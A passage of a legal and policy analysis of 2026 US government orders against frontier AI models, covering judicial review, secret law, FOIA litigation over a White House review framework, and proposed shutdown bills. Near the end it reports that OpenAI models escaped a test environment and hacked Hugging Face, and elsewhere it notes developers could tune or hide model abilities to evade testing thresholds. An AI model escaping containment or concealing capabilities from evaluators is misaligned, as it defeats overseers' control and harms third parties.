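Anthropic had a larger stake than Legion and knew more about the order, but did not join the lawsuit. Its spokesperson responded to the suit by thanking the administration for working to resolve the matter quickly. Yet Anthropic had sued the Pentagon in March, five days after receiving formal notice that it was a supply-chain risk.

Anthropic had different incentives in the two disputes. By March the president and the defense secretary had publicly attacked it, and it had presented evidence that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. It had little goodwill left to protect at the Pentagon. In June, Lutnick's department was negotiating and could restore the models at any time. Suing over the export order would hardly have been faster, even with a quick ruling. Judge Lin blocked the Pentagon's measures 17 days after Anthropic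 sued, and an equally fast ruling on a suit filed on 13 June would have come on 30 June, the day Lutnick lifted the controls.

Rivals can also benefit while a company fights the government. Huamani (2026) reports in *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* that OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the February action against Anthropic. Huamani also noted that both companies were preparing to go public, a time when investors may not welcome a new dispute with the government. But a lawsuit need not end cooperation. Lin observed that the government was discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos even while defending the supply-chain designation in court.

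When targets settle, the law develops slowly and in a lopsided way. No court has decided whether giving customers access to a model is an export, so the Commerce Department can use the same theory in its next letter. The government can also lift orders it expects to lose in court and keep defending those it expects to win, and the resulting decisions would make its powers look stronger than they are. Anthropic's settlement was still sensible for Anthropic and for customers who wanted the model back, but it left the next company to receive a letter worse off.

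A trade association can sometimes sue on behalf of a reluctant member, but it normally has to show that at least one member could sue in its own right. If the directive concerns only one developer, everyone will know which member that is. Associations and employees of rival companies filed briefs supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon, but only after Anthropic had sued.

### Classified evidence and deference

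If a challenge to an AI directive goes ahead, the government may want to rely on evidence the challenger is not allowed to see. Courts have several ways of handling this.

Commerce Department rules expressly allow the government to give a reviewing court classified material without showing it to the other side, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Appeals and Judicial Review*. This keeps the material secret, but the judge hears only the government's explanation of it. A judge who reads that a model can break into a power grid may not think to ask whether an older public model can do the same, though an engineer at the company would check that first.

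In *Al Haramain v. Treasury* (2012), the Ninth Circuit reviewed the Treasury's decision to freeze the assets of an Oregon charity it linked to terrorism. The court held that the Treasury should have considered offering the charity an unclassified summary or letting a lawyer with a security clearance read the file. The charity lost anyway, because the judges thought neither measure would have changed the result. Cleared lawyers for detainees at Guantánamo Bay have read secret evidence for years, but they generally cannot discuss it with their clients.

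The state-secrets privilege lets the government keep evidence out of a case entirely. The Supreme Court recognised the privilege in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), a case brought by the widows of three civilians killed in a military plane crash. The Air Force withheld its accident report because the report might reveal secret equipment, and the Court upheld the refusal without reading it. When the report became public decades later, the families found evidence of poor maintenance and no secrets worth protecting, but an appeals court declined to reopen the case. A judge may dismiss a lawsuit that cannot continue fairly without privileged evidence, so the government could sometimes defeat a challenge to an AI directive without defending the directive on its merits.

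Judges can also avoid the problem by deciding on public evidence alone. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the government had filed classified material to defend a law that would ban the app unless its Chinese owner sold it. The Supreme Court upheld the law without relying on that material. This approach is fairer to the challenger, but it works only if the government can explain enough in public.

Judges defer heavily to officials' predictions about national security, even when they can see the evidence. In the supply-chain case, the 2018 Act required Hegseth to determine in writing that less intrusive measures were not reasonably available. Anthropic's lawyer argued that the Pentagon could simply have stopped buying Claude, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit still found "ample support"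 for the department's view of the risk. Lin looked more closely at the government's motives and found that its measures reflected "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic". Deference is usually reasonable on questions about how a foreign army might use a model, but much less so on questions about an official's motives.

In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to interpret statutes themselves rather than accept an agency's reasonable reading. But the Court based that ruling on a section of the Administrative Procedure Act that the export statute excludes. A company arguing that export officials exceeded their powers must show a clear violation, and this requirement protects officials in much the same way as the old deference did.

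### Appealing inside the Commerce Department

The export regulations allow anyone "directly and adversely affected" by an action of the Bureau of Industry and Security to file an internal appeal with the under secretary who heads it (15 C.F.R. Part 756), so a customer like Legion might qualify, not just the developer. The rule lists several decisions that nobody can appeal, including refusals to remove a company from certain blacklists, but is-informed letters are not among them.

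The appellant has 45 days to file a full written statement and may ask for an informal hearing, which the under secretary can refuse. The under secretary must decide the appeal within "a reasonable time" and give written reasons, and his decision is final. The original order stays in force unless he agrees to suspend it.

In June, Kessler would have been deciding whether to overrule Lutnick, his superior, on an order that President Trump had reportedly authorised. The rule also lets him pass the appeal to another official in the bureau, who would be even less likely to reverse the secretary. The department could also argue that the appeal process does not cover an order signed by the secretary, because it is not an action "taken by BIS", the bureau.

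An appeal could still have led to smaller corrections. Kessler might have recommended an exemption for Anthropic's foreign engineers or pointed out a factual mistake that Lutnick was willing to fix. The duty to give written reasons would also have supplied the explanation that the letter lacked. Those reasons would help a company that later goes to court. Having appealed first would also help, because judges sometimes dismiss a challenge when the plaintiff has not used the agency's own process.

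The department has a better procedure for companies that operate private imaging satellites. A hearing officer must examine the facts at a hearing and recommend a decision before the secretary makes the department's final decision. If national security or foreign policy is involved, the secretary consults the secretaries of defense and state where appropriate. The company can then challenge the secretary's decision in court under the APA, according to the Code of Federal Regulations.

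### Four designs for faster review

Congress could create a faster or more independent check on AI orders in at least four ways.

| Design | Speed | Expertise | Independence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expedited review in one named court | Weeks or months without a deadline | Strong on law, weak on AI | High | Somebody has to sue |
| Prior approval by a judge | Hours, with a judge on call | Strong on law, weak on AI | High, but the judge hears only the government | Approval may become routine |
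| Independent technical panel | Days for a specific flaw, longer for overall risk | Strong on AI, weak on law | Depends on who appoints and pays the members | Cannot settle whether the order is lawful |
| Automatic expiry unless a second body ratifies | The order takes effect at once, with review by a fixed date | Depends on the members | Low if they all serve the president | Ratification may become routine |

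#### One named court

Sending cases to a single court, as the 2018 supply-chain Act does, does not by itself make them fast. Anthropic petitioned the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit on 9 March and asked it two days later to suspend the designation. The judges took 28 days to refuse and, after agreeing to speed up the case, decided it 200 days after the petition, according to the court's docket. Anthropic also had to file before it knew the government's full reasons. It received the written determination behind the designation only on 19 March, according to its brief to the court (2026).

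Congress would therefore need to set deadlines for handing over the evidence and for a first ruling. It would also need to change the test for temporary relief, because a company can hardly make a strong case against evidence it has not yet seen. The order refusing a suspension, reproduced by the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), required Anthropic to make a "strong showing" that it would win and to show irreparable harm. The judges also weighed the harm to the Pentagon and the public interest.

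A single court could build a staff with security clearances and some knowledge of AI. It would also avoid conflicts like the one between the two courts in Anthropic's supply-chain cases. However, a mistake by that court would affect every developer until the Supreme Court corrected it.

#### A judge before the order

Judges already approve secret surveillance in advance, and in an emergency the attorney general can start surveillance first and apply for approval within seven days. Congress could adopt the same arrangement for directives to withdraw an AI model. A judge on call could have read a short application during the hours officials spent pressing Anthropic on 12 June.

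The judge's most useful question would be which statute allows the order. Officials would have had to explain why online access counts as an export before anyone lost access to the model. But with nobody arguing the other side, the judge might miss weaknesses in their answer, and approval would make the order look more legally secure than it was. An advocate with a security clearance could argue against the application, which would add a few hours. This design is weakest when the dispute is about how dangerous the model is, because a judge working alone at night can do little to test a technical claim.

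#### A technical panel

A panel of AI and security experts could repeat the tests and compare the model with others already on the market. In June, such a panel might have determined within days whether weaker models could find and exploit the same software flaws as Fable 5. Its finding would have been more credible than one from Anthropic or the Commerce Department's own testing centre.

Independent experts are hard to find. Many people who understand frontier models work for the developers, own shares in them or hope to be hired by them, and the rest may lack security clearances. A review panel would need fixed terms, strict conflict-of-interest rules and its own access to models and computers. It would also have to report how uncertain its findings are. Experts can show that a bypass works, but how much risk the public should accept is a political judgement that officials who answer to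 voters should make openly.

### The TSA's directives and their oversight board

Some transport security directives already expire automatically. The U.S. Transportation Security Administration (TSA) can issue a binding security directive without notice or public comment if its administrator decides it is needed immediately. The directive lapses after 90 days unless the Transportation Security Oversight Board ratifies it. The U.S. Code requires the board to ratify or disapprove each directive within 30 days of its issue.

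The board's members are the heads of the Homeland Security, Transportation, Justice, Defense and Treasury departments, the director of national intelligence, and a representative of the National Security Council. Officials can send substitutes, and the Homeland Security secretary has delegated the chair to a deputy. The TSA's superiors therefore lead the review, but officials from outside Homeland Security also take part. This is better than Part 756, under which a subordinate would review the secretary's order.

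The TSA has used these directives to make railways and transit systems report cyberattacks, plan for them and protect critical computers. The Department of Homeland Security's *Ratification of Security Directives* (2025) lists nine rail and transit directives issued between December 2021 and July 2024. The board ratified each one 27 to 30 days after the TSA issued it, so senior officials from across the government can repeatedly meet a short deadline. But the list covers only ratified directives, so it does not show whether the board ever rejects one or persuades the TSA to change a draft.

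In addition to board review, companies can take TSA orders to a federal appeals court. Under the U.S. Code, they have 60 days to file, either in the D.C. Circuit or in the circuit where they are based.

When the board ratified the directives of 2023 and 2024, it weakened its own check by allowing the TSA to extend them later without another vote, provided the administrator left the requirements unchanged, recorded a finding that conditions justified the extension, and notified the board. This saves time when a threat persists, but it defeats the main purpose of an expiry date, which is to make someone outside the agency look at the evidence again.

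Officials can also avoid the board by using a different power. The Department of Homeland Security's *Recommendation Regarding Emergency Action in Aviation* explains that the TSA issued one emergency amendment for aviation under separate regulations that do not require ratification. An expiry rule for AI that covered only export controls would have the same gap.

The TSA's deadlines are too long for AI. Lutnick lifted the June order after 18 days, so a similar board would not yet have had to meet. A 14-day limit would have required a decision by 26 June, the day he let some organisations use Mythos 5 again. Fable 5 might have returned only four days earlier than it did, but keeping it offline any longer would have required somebody other than Lutnick to examine the evidence and the legal basis.

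The board's membership would also need to change, because a board made up only of the president's appointees would be unlikely to reject an order the president had personally approved. Congress could add cleared technical experts and a retired judge with fixed terms, and require at least one of them to vote for ratification. It would also have to stop officials from reissuing an expired order without new evidence. The main security risk is that a dangerous model could return to use just because the board failed to meet, so the law could allow one short extension by a recorded vote.

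Unlike expedited court review, expiry works even if the developer is afraid to sue. Congress could extend it to requests by requiring officials to register any request to delay or withdraw a model and, if the board has not ratified the request within 14 days, to tell the developer that it has lapsed. A developer that still fears the agency might keep holding the model back, but it could no longer tell its customers that the government was asking it to.

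## Publication and the problem of secret law

The White House finished its framework for reviewing frontier models at the start of August 2026. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Fortune, 2026) reports that it went through the document that week with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other large companies. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) says officials mostly left out smaller and open-source developers. Officials have not published the text, so most of the large companies' competitors and customers do not know the rules. One official told Axios that just because things are unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (quoted in Protect Democracy's *Complaint*, 2026).

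### Why governments publish their laws

In *The Morality of Law* (1964), the legal philosopher Lon Fuller explained the need for publication with a story about a king called Rex, who tries to reform his country's law and fails in eight different ways. At one point Rex writes a code for deciding his subjects' disputes but keeps its contents secret, which his subjects resent. Fuller thought a ruler who fails completely in any of the eight ways, including by not publishing the rules, has failed to make law at all, rather than made bad law.

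Fuller gave three reasons for publishing statutes even though hardly anyone reads them. A few people do read them and others follow their example, nobody can criticise a rule they have not seen, and officials can ignore an unpublished rule without anyone noticing. The last reason matters most for AI. If the NSA's director applied one threshold to Anthropic and a looser one to a company the president liked, outsiders would have no published text to compare with his decisions.

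Fuller was mainly thinking of people who have to obey the law. The philosopher Christopher Kutz wrote *Secret Law and the Value of Publicity* (2009) after the disclosure of secret Justice Department memos on interrogation, which required nothing of ordinary Americans. Kutz still objected to such law because citizens of a democracy understand themselves as a political community partly through their laws. If the laws are secret, citizens do not know what their government is doing in their name. On this view, the framework could wrong the public even if every developer had a copy.

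### How scholars define secret law

Dakota Rudesill, in *Coming to Terms with Secret Law* (2015), defines secret law as legal authority that requires compliance but is classified or otherwise unpublished. He found examples in all three branches, including Justice Department opinions, rulings of the surveillance court, and classified annexes to congressional reports. He distinguishes secret law, such as a rule for when an agency may recruit spies, from secret facts, such as a spy's name. He thinks secret law is harder to justify under the Constitution than secret facts. He would tolerate some secret law if published law overrides it, it never creates a crime, the government announces that it exists, and it normally has dates for expiry and publication.

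Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center reported in *The New Era of Secret Law* (2016) that at least 74 Justice Department legal opinions and similar documents on national security, from 2002 to 2009, were still classified. She proposed letting officials withhold law only when publishing it was highly likely to lead to serious harm, such as deaths or major economic damage.

A technology company that receives surveillance orders learns how the government interprets the surveillance statutes, while the public sees only the statutes. In *Online Service Providers and Surveillance Law Transparency* (2016), Jonathan Manes treated these interpretations as a kind of secret law and argued that companies could reveal them without revealing the operational details of an investigation. AI developers that receive nonpublic directives are in much the same position, because they also learn how the government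 reads the law.

The framework is a borderline case because developers may decline to join it. But the officials who run it presumably have to follow it when they decide which models it covers and who gets early access, so it is law for them. Their decisions affect everyone who is waiting for a model.

### The case for some secrecy

Publishing a rule can defeat its purpose. Congress lets the Internal Revenue Service withhold the standards it uses to choose tax returns for audit, because tax cheats who knew them would keep their returns just within the limits. Similarly, an AI developer that knows officials will review any model scoring above 70% on a hacking test may be tempted to train a model to score 69%.

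Meir Dan-Cohen generalized this idea in *Decision Rules and Conduct Rules* (1984). He imagined a society with a soundproof wall between citizens and officials. Citizens hear the rules about how to behave, and officials hear the rules about how to judge that behavior. Some rules might work better if only officials heard them. For example, a court should sometimes excuse a person who committed a crime under threat, but people who counted on that excuse might give in to threats too easily.

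His argument could justify hiding the score that triggers closer scrutiny of a model. It is a much less convincing reason to hide the procedure that follows, because companies have to plan around that procedure. The White House also withheld the framework from the wrong people. Officials cannot be hiding it to stop the leading developers from gaming it, because those developers have read it.

Secrecy has better justifications here. Foreign spies could use a list of the companies that hold an unreleased model to decide where to look for it. A detailed account of what government testers can detect would also reveal what they miss. Officials who are still learning may revise a private document more freely than one that lawyers and reporters are studying. According to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026), defenders of the secrecy cited national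 security and ongoing changes to the document.

### When a private letter becomes law for others

The Commerce Department's June letter was not secret law, even in the four days before Bloomberg published its full text, because it was an order to one company, Anthropic, about two models. Anthropic could read the full letter but complained that it lacked the reasons for the order, which is a problem of notice.

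A private directive raises a different problem when officials apply its criteria to other companies. Suppose the department sends private letters to three developers because each has a model that scored above a certain threshold on a test. A fourth developer cannot read those letters, but officials will treat its model the same way. The letters then become a body of precedent that only the government can consult. In June, an official said that any model at the level of Mythos would have to go through the administration, which suggests that this had already begun.

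A single letter can contain a legal interpretation that matters to everybody. In 2004 the FBI sent a national security letter, a demand for customer records that needs no judge's approval, to Nicholas Merrill, who ran a small internet company in New York. The letter concerned one customer and forbade Merrill to discuss it. A court lifted the last restrictions in 2015, and Merrill revealed what the FBI had thought it could demand without a warrant, including records of a person's online purchases and the internet addresses of everyone they corresponded with. Every internet user in the country had an interest in that interpretation, but Merrill could not disclose it for eleven years. Lutnick's letter likewise rested on the claim that giving a foreigner access to a model is an export, which would apply to every cloud-based AI service.

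### What agencies must publish without a request

FOIA's opening provisions require agencies to publish some documents even if nobody requests them. Under 5 U.S.C. 552(a)(1), an agency must print its procedures, general rules and general statements of policy in the Federal Register. Under section 552(a)(2), it must post online its final opinions and orders in the cases it decides, any policy statements and interpretations it has adopted but not printed there, and staff instructions that affect the public.

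Under the statute, an agency may not hold an unpublished rule against anyone who lacked "actual and timely notice" of its terms, and a similar provision limits its use of unposted orders as precedent. These provisions protect companies much better than citizens, because neither helps a voter who just wants to know the rules. Even so, Google attended the White House meeting, so it could hardly claim ignorance of the framework. An uninvited start-up could object if officials penalised it for ignoring the framework, but it would have trouble identifying the penalty because the framework is formally voluntary.

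The June letter is a harder case. The export statute's exemption from the APA does not extend to FOIA. If the letter was a final order in an adjudication, FOIA arguably required the department to post it. The department would reply that an is-informed letter does not decide a "case", or that a FOIA exemption applies. But the export statute's confidentiality clause mainly protects information connected with licence applications, and nobody had applied for a licence.

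Federal courts in Washington, D.C. can enforce an agency's duty to post documents only indirectly. The D.C. Circuit held in 2017 that a judge may order an agency to give the documents to the person who sued, but not to publish them for everyone. The plaintiff can then put them online.

### The working law doctrine

The leading case on secret law under FOIA is *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck & Co.* (1975). Sears wanted memos in which lawyers at the National Labor Relations Board decided whether to bring complaints against employers and unions. The board claimed that the memos were internal advice. The Supreme Court held that the board had to release memos deciding against a complaint, because those decisions ended the matter and the memos were therefore final opinions. The board could withhold memos approving a complaint, since they were preparation for litigation. The Court reasoned that the public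 has little interest in advice an agency may reject, but a great interest in the reasons behind its actual decisions, its "working law".

An agency's advice can be working law even if it is not binding. In *Tax Analysts v. IRS* (1997), the D.C. Circuit held that the legal analysis in advice from the IRS's head office to its field staff was working law. The staff were free to disregard the advice but usually followed it. So the government cannot withhold the AI framework merely because its title includes the word "voluntary."

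### Protect Democracy's request and lawsuit

On 7 August 2026, Protect Democracy requested six categories of records from the Treasury, the Bureau of Industry and Security, and two White House offices, one responsible for cyber policy and the other for science and technology policy. It wanted the framework's text, the terms and participants, and the legal authority for the framework and for Gold Eagle, the cybersecurity clearinghouse. It did not ask for the classified benchmark or the threshold for covering a model.

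The Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) replied ten days later that it would need more than 20 days because of "limited resources". It had proposed its FOIA regulations only in March, and its *2025 Chief FOIA Officer Report* (2026) describes one full-time contract specialist who helps ONCD's lawyers with requests. The Bureau of Industry and Security and the Treasury missed the ten-day deadline for deciding whether to speed up the request.

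Protect Democracy sued on 1 September and asked for a preliminary injunction. Its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) proposed that the agencies search by 15 September and produce the records by the end of the month. It argued that new models were already passing through the review under rules nobody could examine "in time to matter". The usual pace of FOIA responses supports this argument. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* reports that the Department of Education took an average of 171 days to answer a simple request. According to the Freedom of the Press Foundation, the Justice Department agreed to expedite one request and then estimated that it would take 620 days. A developer might replace its best model more than once in that time.

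The White House also faced pressure outside the lawsuit. In August, a U.S. Senate (2026) letter asked for an unclassified account of the policy on access to models, with a classified annex if necessary. On 9 September, more than 25 organisations from the left and the right, including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), signed a letter asking the president to publish the framework. They accepted that there might be legitimate reasons to withhold parts of it.

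The government produced the first documents quickly, releasing 132 pages by 15 September, but nearly all of them were blacked out. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that they showed little except that two White House technology officials had taken part in the discussions.

That day the two sides filed a joint report in which Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four categories: the framework, documents that gave companies the terms for joining Gold Eagle, documents identifying the "trusted partners" who get models early, and records of the legal authority for both programmes. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* describes this as an agreement.

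On 30 October the cyber office, writing for all four agencies, withheld all the records. It sent a Vaughn index, a list that describes each withheld record and gives the agency's reasons for withholding it. The index lists 30 records totalling 60 pages, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026).

| Record | Date | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
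|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 31 July | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security, with discussion of legal authority | 24 May | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which partners officials had cleared | 25 June to 17 September | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

The index shows that officials had been telling developers since late June which partners they had cleared for access before release. The cyber office explained that it took the names from customer lists the companies had submitted, so it seems that developers propose partners and the government approves them. This fits with Axios's source calling OpenAI's first GPT-5.6 partners "government-approved", although the index does not connect any message to that model.

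The agencies listed no document with terms for joining Gold Eagle, which the White House had launched in July. Their only record on legal authority was a draft that predated the final order by nine days. Either the agencies searched narrowly, or they wrote no later legal justification.

### Testing the exemptions

If a judge rules on the withholdings, the judge will review them afresh and the agencies will have to justify each one, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado explained in another FOIA case. Usually an agency must also show that disclosure would foreseeably harm the interest the exemption protects, and must release any part of a record it can reasonably separate from the secret parts. Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on the claims by 6 November.

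#### Exemption 1: classified information

Exemption 1 covers properly classified information. To classify information, an official with that authority must determine that its disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and must be able to identify or describe the damage (D.C. Circuit, 2025).

The claim conflicts with what the government did in August, when an official described the framework as unclassified and large companies discussed it at the White House. The president's June order also called for a classified benchmark but not a classified framework. If officials classified the framework only after receiving the FOIA request, the executive order on classification required a senior official's direction and a separate decision for each document. The cyber office also predicted "grave damage", which is not one of that order's three levels: damage, serious damage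 and exceptionally grave damage. The wording may just be careless, but a sworn explanation would have to be more exact.

The government could answer that the anonymous official may have been wrong about the document's status, that the companies may have sent people with security clearances, or that the framework may describe the benchmark. Judges defer to such explanations more than to most. Even so, a classified number in a document justifies redacting only that number. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute told The Daily Signal that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but "no good reason to hide how the program works".

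#### Exemption 3: secrecy under another statute

Exemption 3 applies when another statute requires or permits secrecy. The agencies rely on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures" shared with the federal government. A company can therefore report a software flaw without the report becoming public.

This is the weakest claim for the framework. The government wrote the document and showed it to companies, which is the reverse of the sharing the Act describes. A review procedure is also not a threat indicator in any ordinary sense. Officials could argue that early access is a defensive measure because it lets trusted partners repair their systems, but the Act defines a defensive measure as something applied to an information system. The names of a developer's customers do not fit either definition much better.

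The government has stretched this exemption to cover AI records before. The Intercept (2019) reported that the Pentagon claimed it could withhold every record requested about Project Maven, a military AI programme, under a law on critical infrastructure.

#### Exemption 4: confidential business information

Exemption 4 protects confidential commercial information obtained from a person or company. Since *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader* (2019), the main test has been whether the owner customarily and actually keeps the information private. Customer lists often meet that test, so the agencies have a good argument for withholding the names of partners that have not identified themselves.

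A company supplied its own list of proposed partners, but the government decided whether to approve them. Protect Democracy could reasonably ask for the messages with the names removed. The messages might show how many partners officials cleared, for how long and on what conditions. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it was unclear in August whether foreign governments could qualify. A sentence about eligibility could answer that question without identifying a customer.

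#### Exemption 5: privileged advice

Exemption 5 lets agencies withhold internal documents that they could keep from an opponent in litigation, such as legal advice and preliminary discussion. The draft executive order easily qualifies because it came before the final decision and, according to the index, included discussion with the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. To obtain it, Protect Democracy would probably have to show that officials later adopted the legal reasoning as their own.

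The framework is different because officials appear to have finished it. Forlini (2026), in *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, described the companies as reviewing "the current draft" on 4 August, but the agencies' index labels the executive order a draft and not the framework. In *U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service v. Sierra Club* (2021), the Supreme Court asked whether an agency treats a document as its settled position, whatever the document is called. An agency that has cleared partners under a framework for months has presumably settled on it, even if it plans revisions.

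The document is also probably not internal. The Supreme Court held in 2001 that letters from Native American tribes to the Interior Department were not internal communications, because the tribes were pursuing their own claims to scarce water. AI companies have at least as much at stake in rules about their own products.

The government's best argument under Exemption 5 is the presidential communications privilege, which can protect even final documents. The privilege can cover a document held by an agency, so Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, who filed his own request, oversimplified when he told The Daily Signal that these agencies "do not have executive privilege". But in 2013 a federal judge in Washington ordered the release of an unclassified presidential directive on foreign aid that the White House had distributed widely within the government, objecting that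 the government's theory would allow "governance by 'secret law'". Her ruling does not bind other judges, but her reasoning applies with more force to a document that officials showed to private companies.

The agencies claim that they could not separate a single releasable sentence from the 60 pages, which is hard to believe. Some of the framework presumably repeats the president's published order, including the 30-day window. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia once found that 19 documents the CIA had withheld in full were already public, and ordered the CIA to produce them. FOIA also lets a judge read withheld records in private, which would not take long for the framework because it is only seven pages.

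### How other secret orders became partly public

Surveillance law offers more practical experience than FOIA litigation because Congress and the courts have had to decide what companies and the public may learn while investigations continue.

The FBI can attach a gag to a national security letter if it certifies that disclosure could endanger a person, an investigation, national security or diplomatic relations. In 2015 Congress made these gags easier to challenge. A company can tell the government that it wants a court to review the gag, and the government then has 30 days to ask a judge to keep it in force. The FBI also reviews many gags three years after an investigation begins and again when the investigation closes. Companies may publish how many letters they receive, but only in broad ranges. An appeals court upheld these gags in 2017, largely because judges could review them.

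No comparable law bars AI developers from speaking, and Anthropic and OpenAI both made their June directives public. A developer that says nothing about a request is usually choosing to protect its relationship with officials. The NSA's reported plan for security clearances could make silence compulsory, since people with clearances accept a lasting duty of secrecy. Clearances could then stop cryptographers from speaking publicly, without any of the review that Congress added for national security letters.

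The surveillance court's rulings show how a public statute can have a secret meaning. A law passed after the September 2001 attacks let the FBI obtain records "relevant" to a terrorism investigation. In 2006 the court accepted that this could cover the phone records of nearly every American, because some of the records might prove useful. The public learned of that interpretation from Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013. Two years later an appeals court rejected it after hearing arguments from both sides.

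Congress responded in 2015 by requiring the director of national intelligence to review every surveillance-court opinion that contains a significant interpretation of law, and to publish as much of it as practicable. If the whole opinion must stay secret, the government must normally publish a summary of the legal interpretation. In 2024 Congress added a 180-day limit for the review. Intelligence officials still choose the redactions, but the duty to publish applies even if nobody sues. A similar rule for AI would have required the Commerce Department to announce its view that online access is an export, while letting it keep the flaw in Fable 5 secret.

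A British tribunal has gone further, refusing to keep the existence of a dispute secret. In early 2025, newspapers reported that the Home Office had secretly ordered Apple to provide access to its users' encrypted backups. British law forbids a company to reveal such an order without permission. Apple brought a case before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, and the government asked the tribunal to keep the parties' names and the existence of the case secret. The tribunal refused in April. It did not accept that publishing the "bare details of the case" would harm national security, and it called a wholly secret hearing a "truly extraordinary step". It did not confirm that the reports were accurate or release the alleged order. By then Apple had withdrawn its strongest backup encryption from British customers, so the public already knew that something had happened, just as it did when Fable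 5 disappeared in June.

### What each kind of publication would reveal

Officials do not have to choose between a full text and silence. The main options give useful information to different people.

| What officials publish | What an attacker learns | What a rival learns | What a citizen learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria for acting | Which abilities worry officials | What its own model must satisfy | How much risk the government accepts |
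| The fact of a directive | That a model is faulty or unusually powerful | That a competitor's product is late or offline | Who acted, against whom and under which law |
| Redacted text | Perhaps a hint about what is missing | Some of the reasoning | Whether there is a legal basis and an end date |
| Full text after a delay | Little, if the company has repaired the fault | The full reasoning, after any commercial advantage has faded | Whether the danger was real |
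| Periodic totals | Almost nothing | Almost nothing | How often the government intervenes |

Publishing criteria does the most to prevent secret law, because it turns private decisions into a rule that people can read and criticise. It also creates the greatest risk of evasion. Officials could reduce that risk by publishing the kinds of ability they test, the procedure and the consequences, while keeping the test questions and exact cutoff score secret. A developer could still hide a model's abilities during testing, but it already has a copy of the framework and can do that now.

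Publishing the existence of a directive is easiest to justify when a model goes offline, since customers find out within minutes. It is harder to justify when a release is delayed, because an announcement would reveal to foreign spies that a particular laboratory has a model worth stealing, and might embarrass a company that has done nothing wrong. Officials could wait to publish until the developer releases or abandons the model. But OpenAI announced its own delay in June, and no harm from the announcement has come to light.

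When Bloomberg published the June letter, it in effect tested the release of a directive's text. Readers learned the legal grounds, the scope and the lack of an end date, and lawyers quickly found serious problems with them. The letter gave attackers no useful information about how to get past Fable 5's safeguards, because Lutnick had not described the technique. A directive with technical details would need redaction, and heavy redaction can make a page worthless, as the 132 pages from September show. Officials could avoid this by putting the legal authority and duties in the main text and the technical evidence in a separate annex.

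Delaying publication works well for faults that a company can repair. Google's security researchers normally give a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it, and a similar default could apply to the technical annex of an AI directive. Weaknesses in encryption would need a much longer delay. Publication should be automatic unless an official gives written reasons for postponing it, because if someone has to request it first, an inconvenient directive may stay secret long after the danger has gone.

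Publishing only totals is the safest option but the least informative. Totals would have shown how many cases VandeHei was describing when he reported that the administration had rejected or pulled back "several models", but not whether any of those decisions was right. The ranges that Congress allows for surveillance orders are too broad to use here. If officials issued six AI directives in a year, a report of "0 to 249" would not show that they had issued any. The government would have to publish an exact national total, count orders separately from requests, and omit company names where they would expose an unreleased model.

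Congress can probably require any of this for unclassified material. A statute required the administration to publish a database showing how it was releasing money to agencies, and in 2025 the administration took the database down. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found "nothing unconstitutional" about the requirement and told the government to comply (*Memorandum Opinion*, 2025). A law that forced officials to reveal classified test results would face a much stronger constitutional objection, because presidents have long claimed the final say over military and intelligence secrets.

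## What proposed and existing AI laws would require

By early December 2026, members of Congress had proposed four bills that would let the government stop a frontier model, but none had become law. Existing American laws offer little precedent for these bills. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found signs of a consensus that developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks. These frameworks show the public how a developer manages danger, but they don't explain when officials may stop a model.

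Three of the four House members who sent Lutnick the twelve questions in June have since sponsored one of these bills.

- AI Kill Switch Act: Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026).
- FRONTIER Act: Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, led the July version, and Scott Franklin co-sponsored it. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Trahan has since revised the bill, but Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.
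- MONITOR Act: Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, announced it on 3 December in a news release carried by Targeted News Service.
- SAFE AI Act: Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline on 19 November and later a discussion draft.

### A shutdown order after an incident

Lieu and Moran designed the Kill Switch Act for models that escape human control. An August article, *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), describes a recent example in which OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI software.

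The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would let the secretary of homeland security order a company to suspend certain accounts, cut off all users or shut down an AI system. The action would have to be proportionate. The secretary would act through the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The bill covers AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, if the company earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year.

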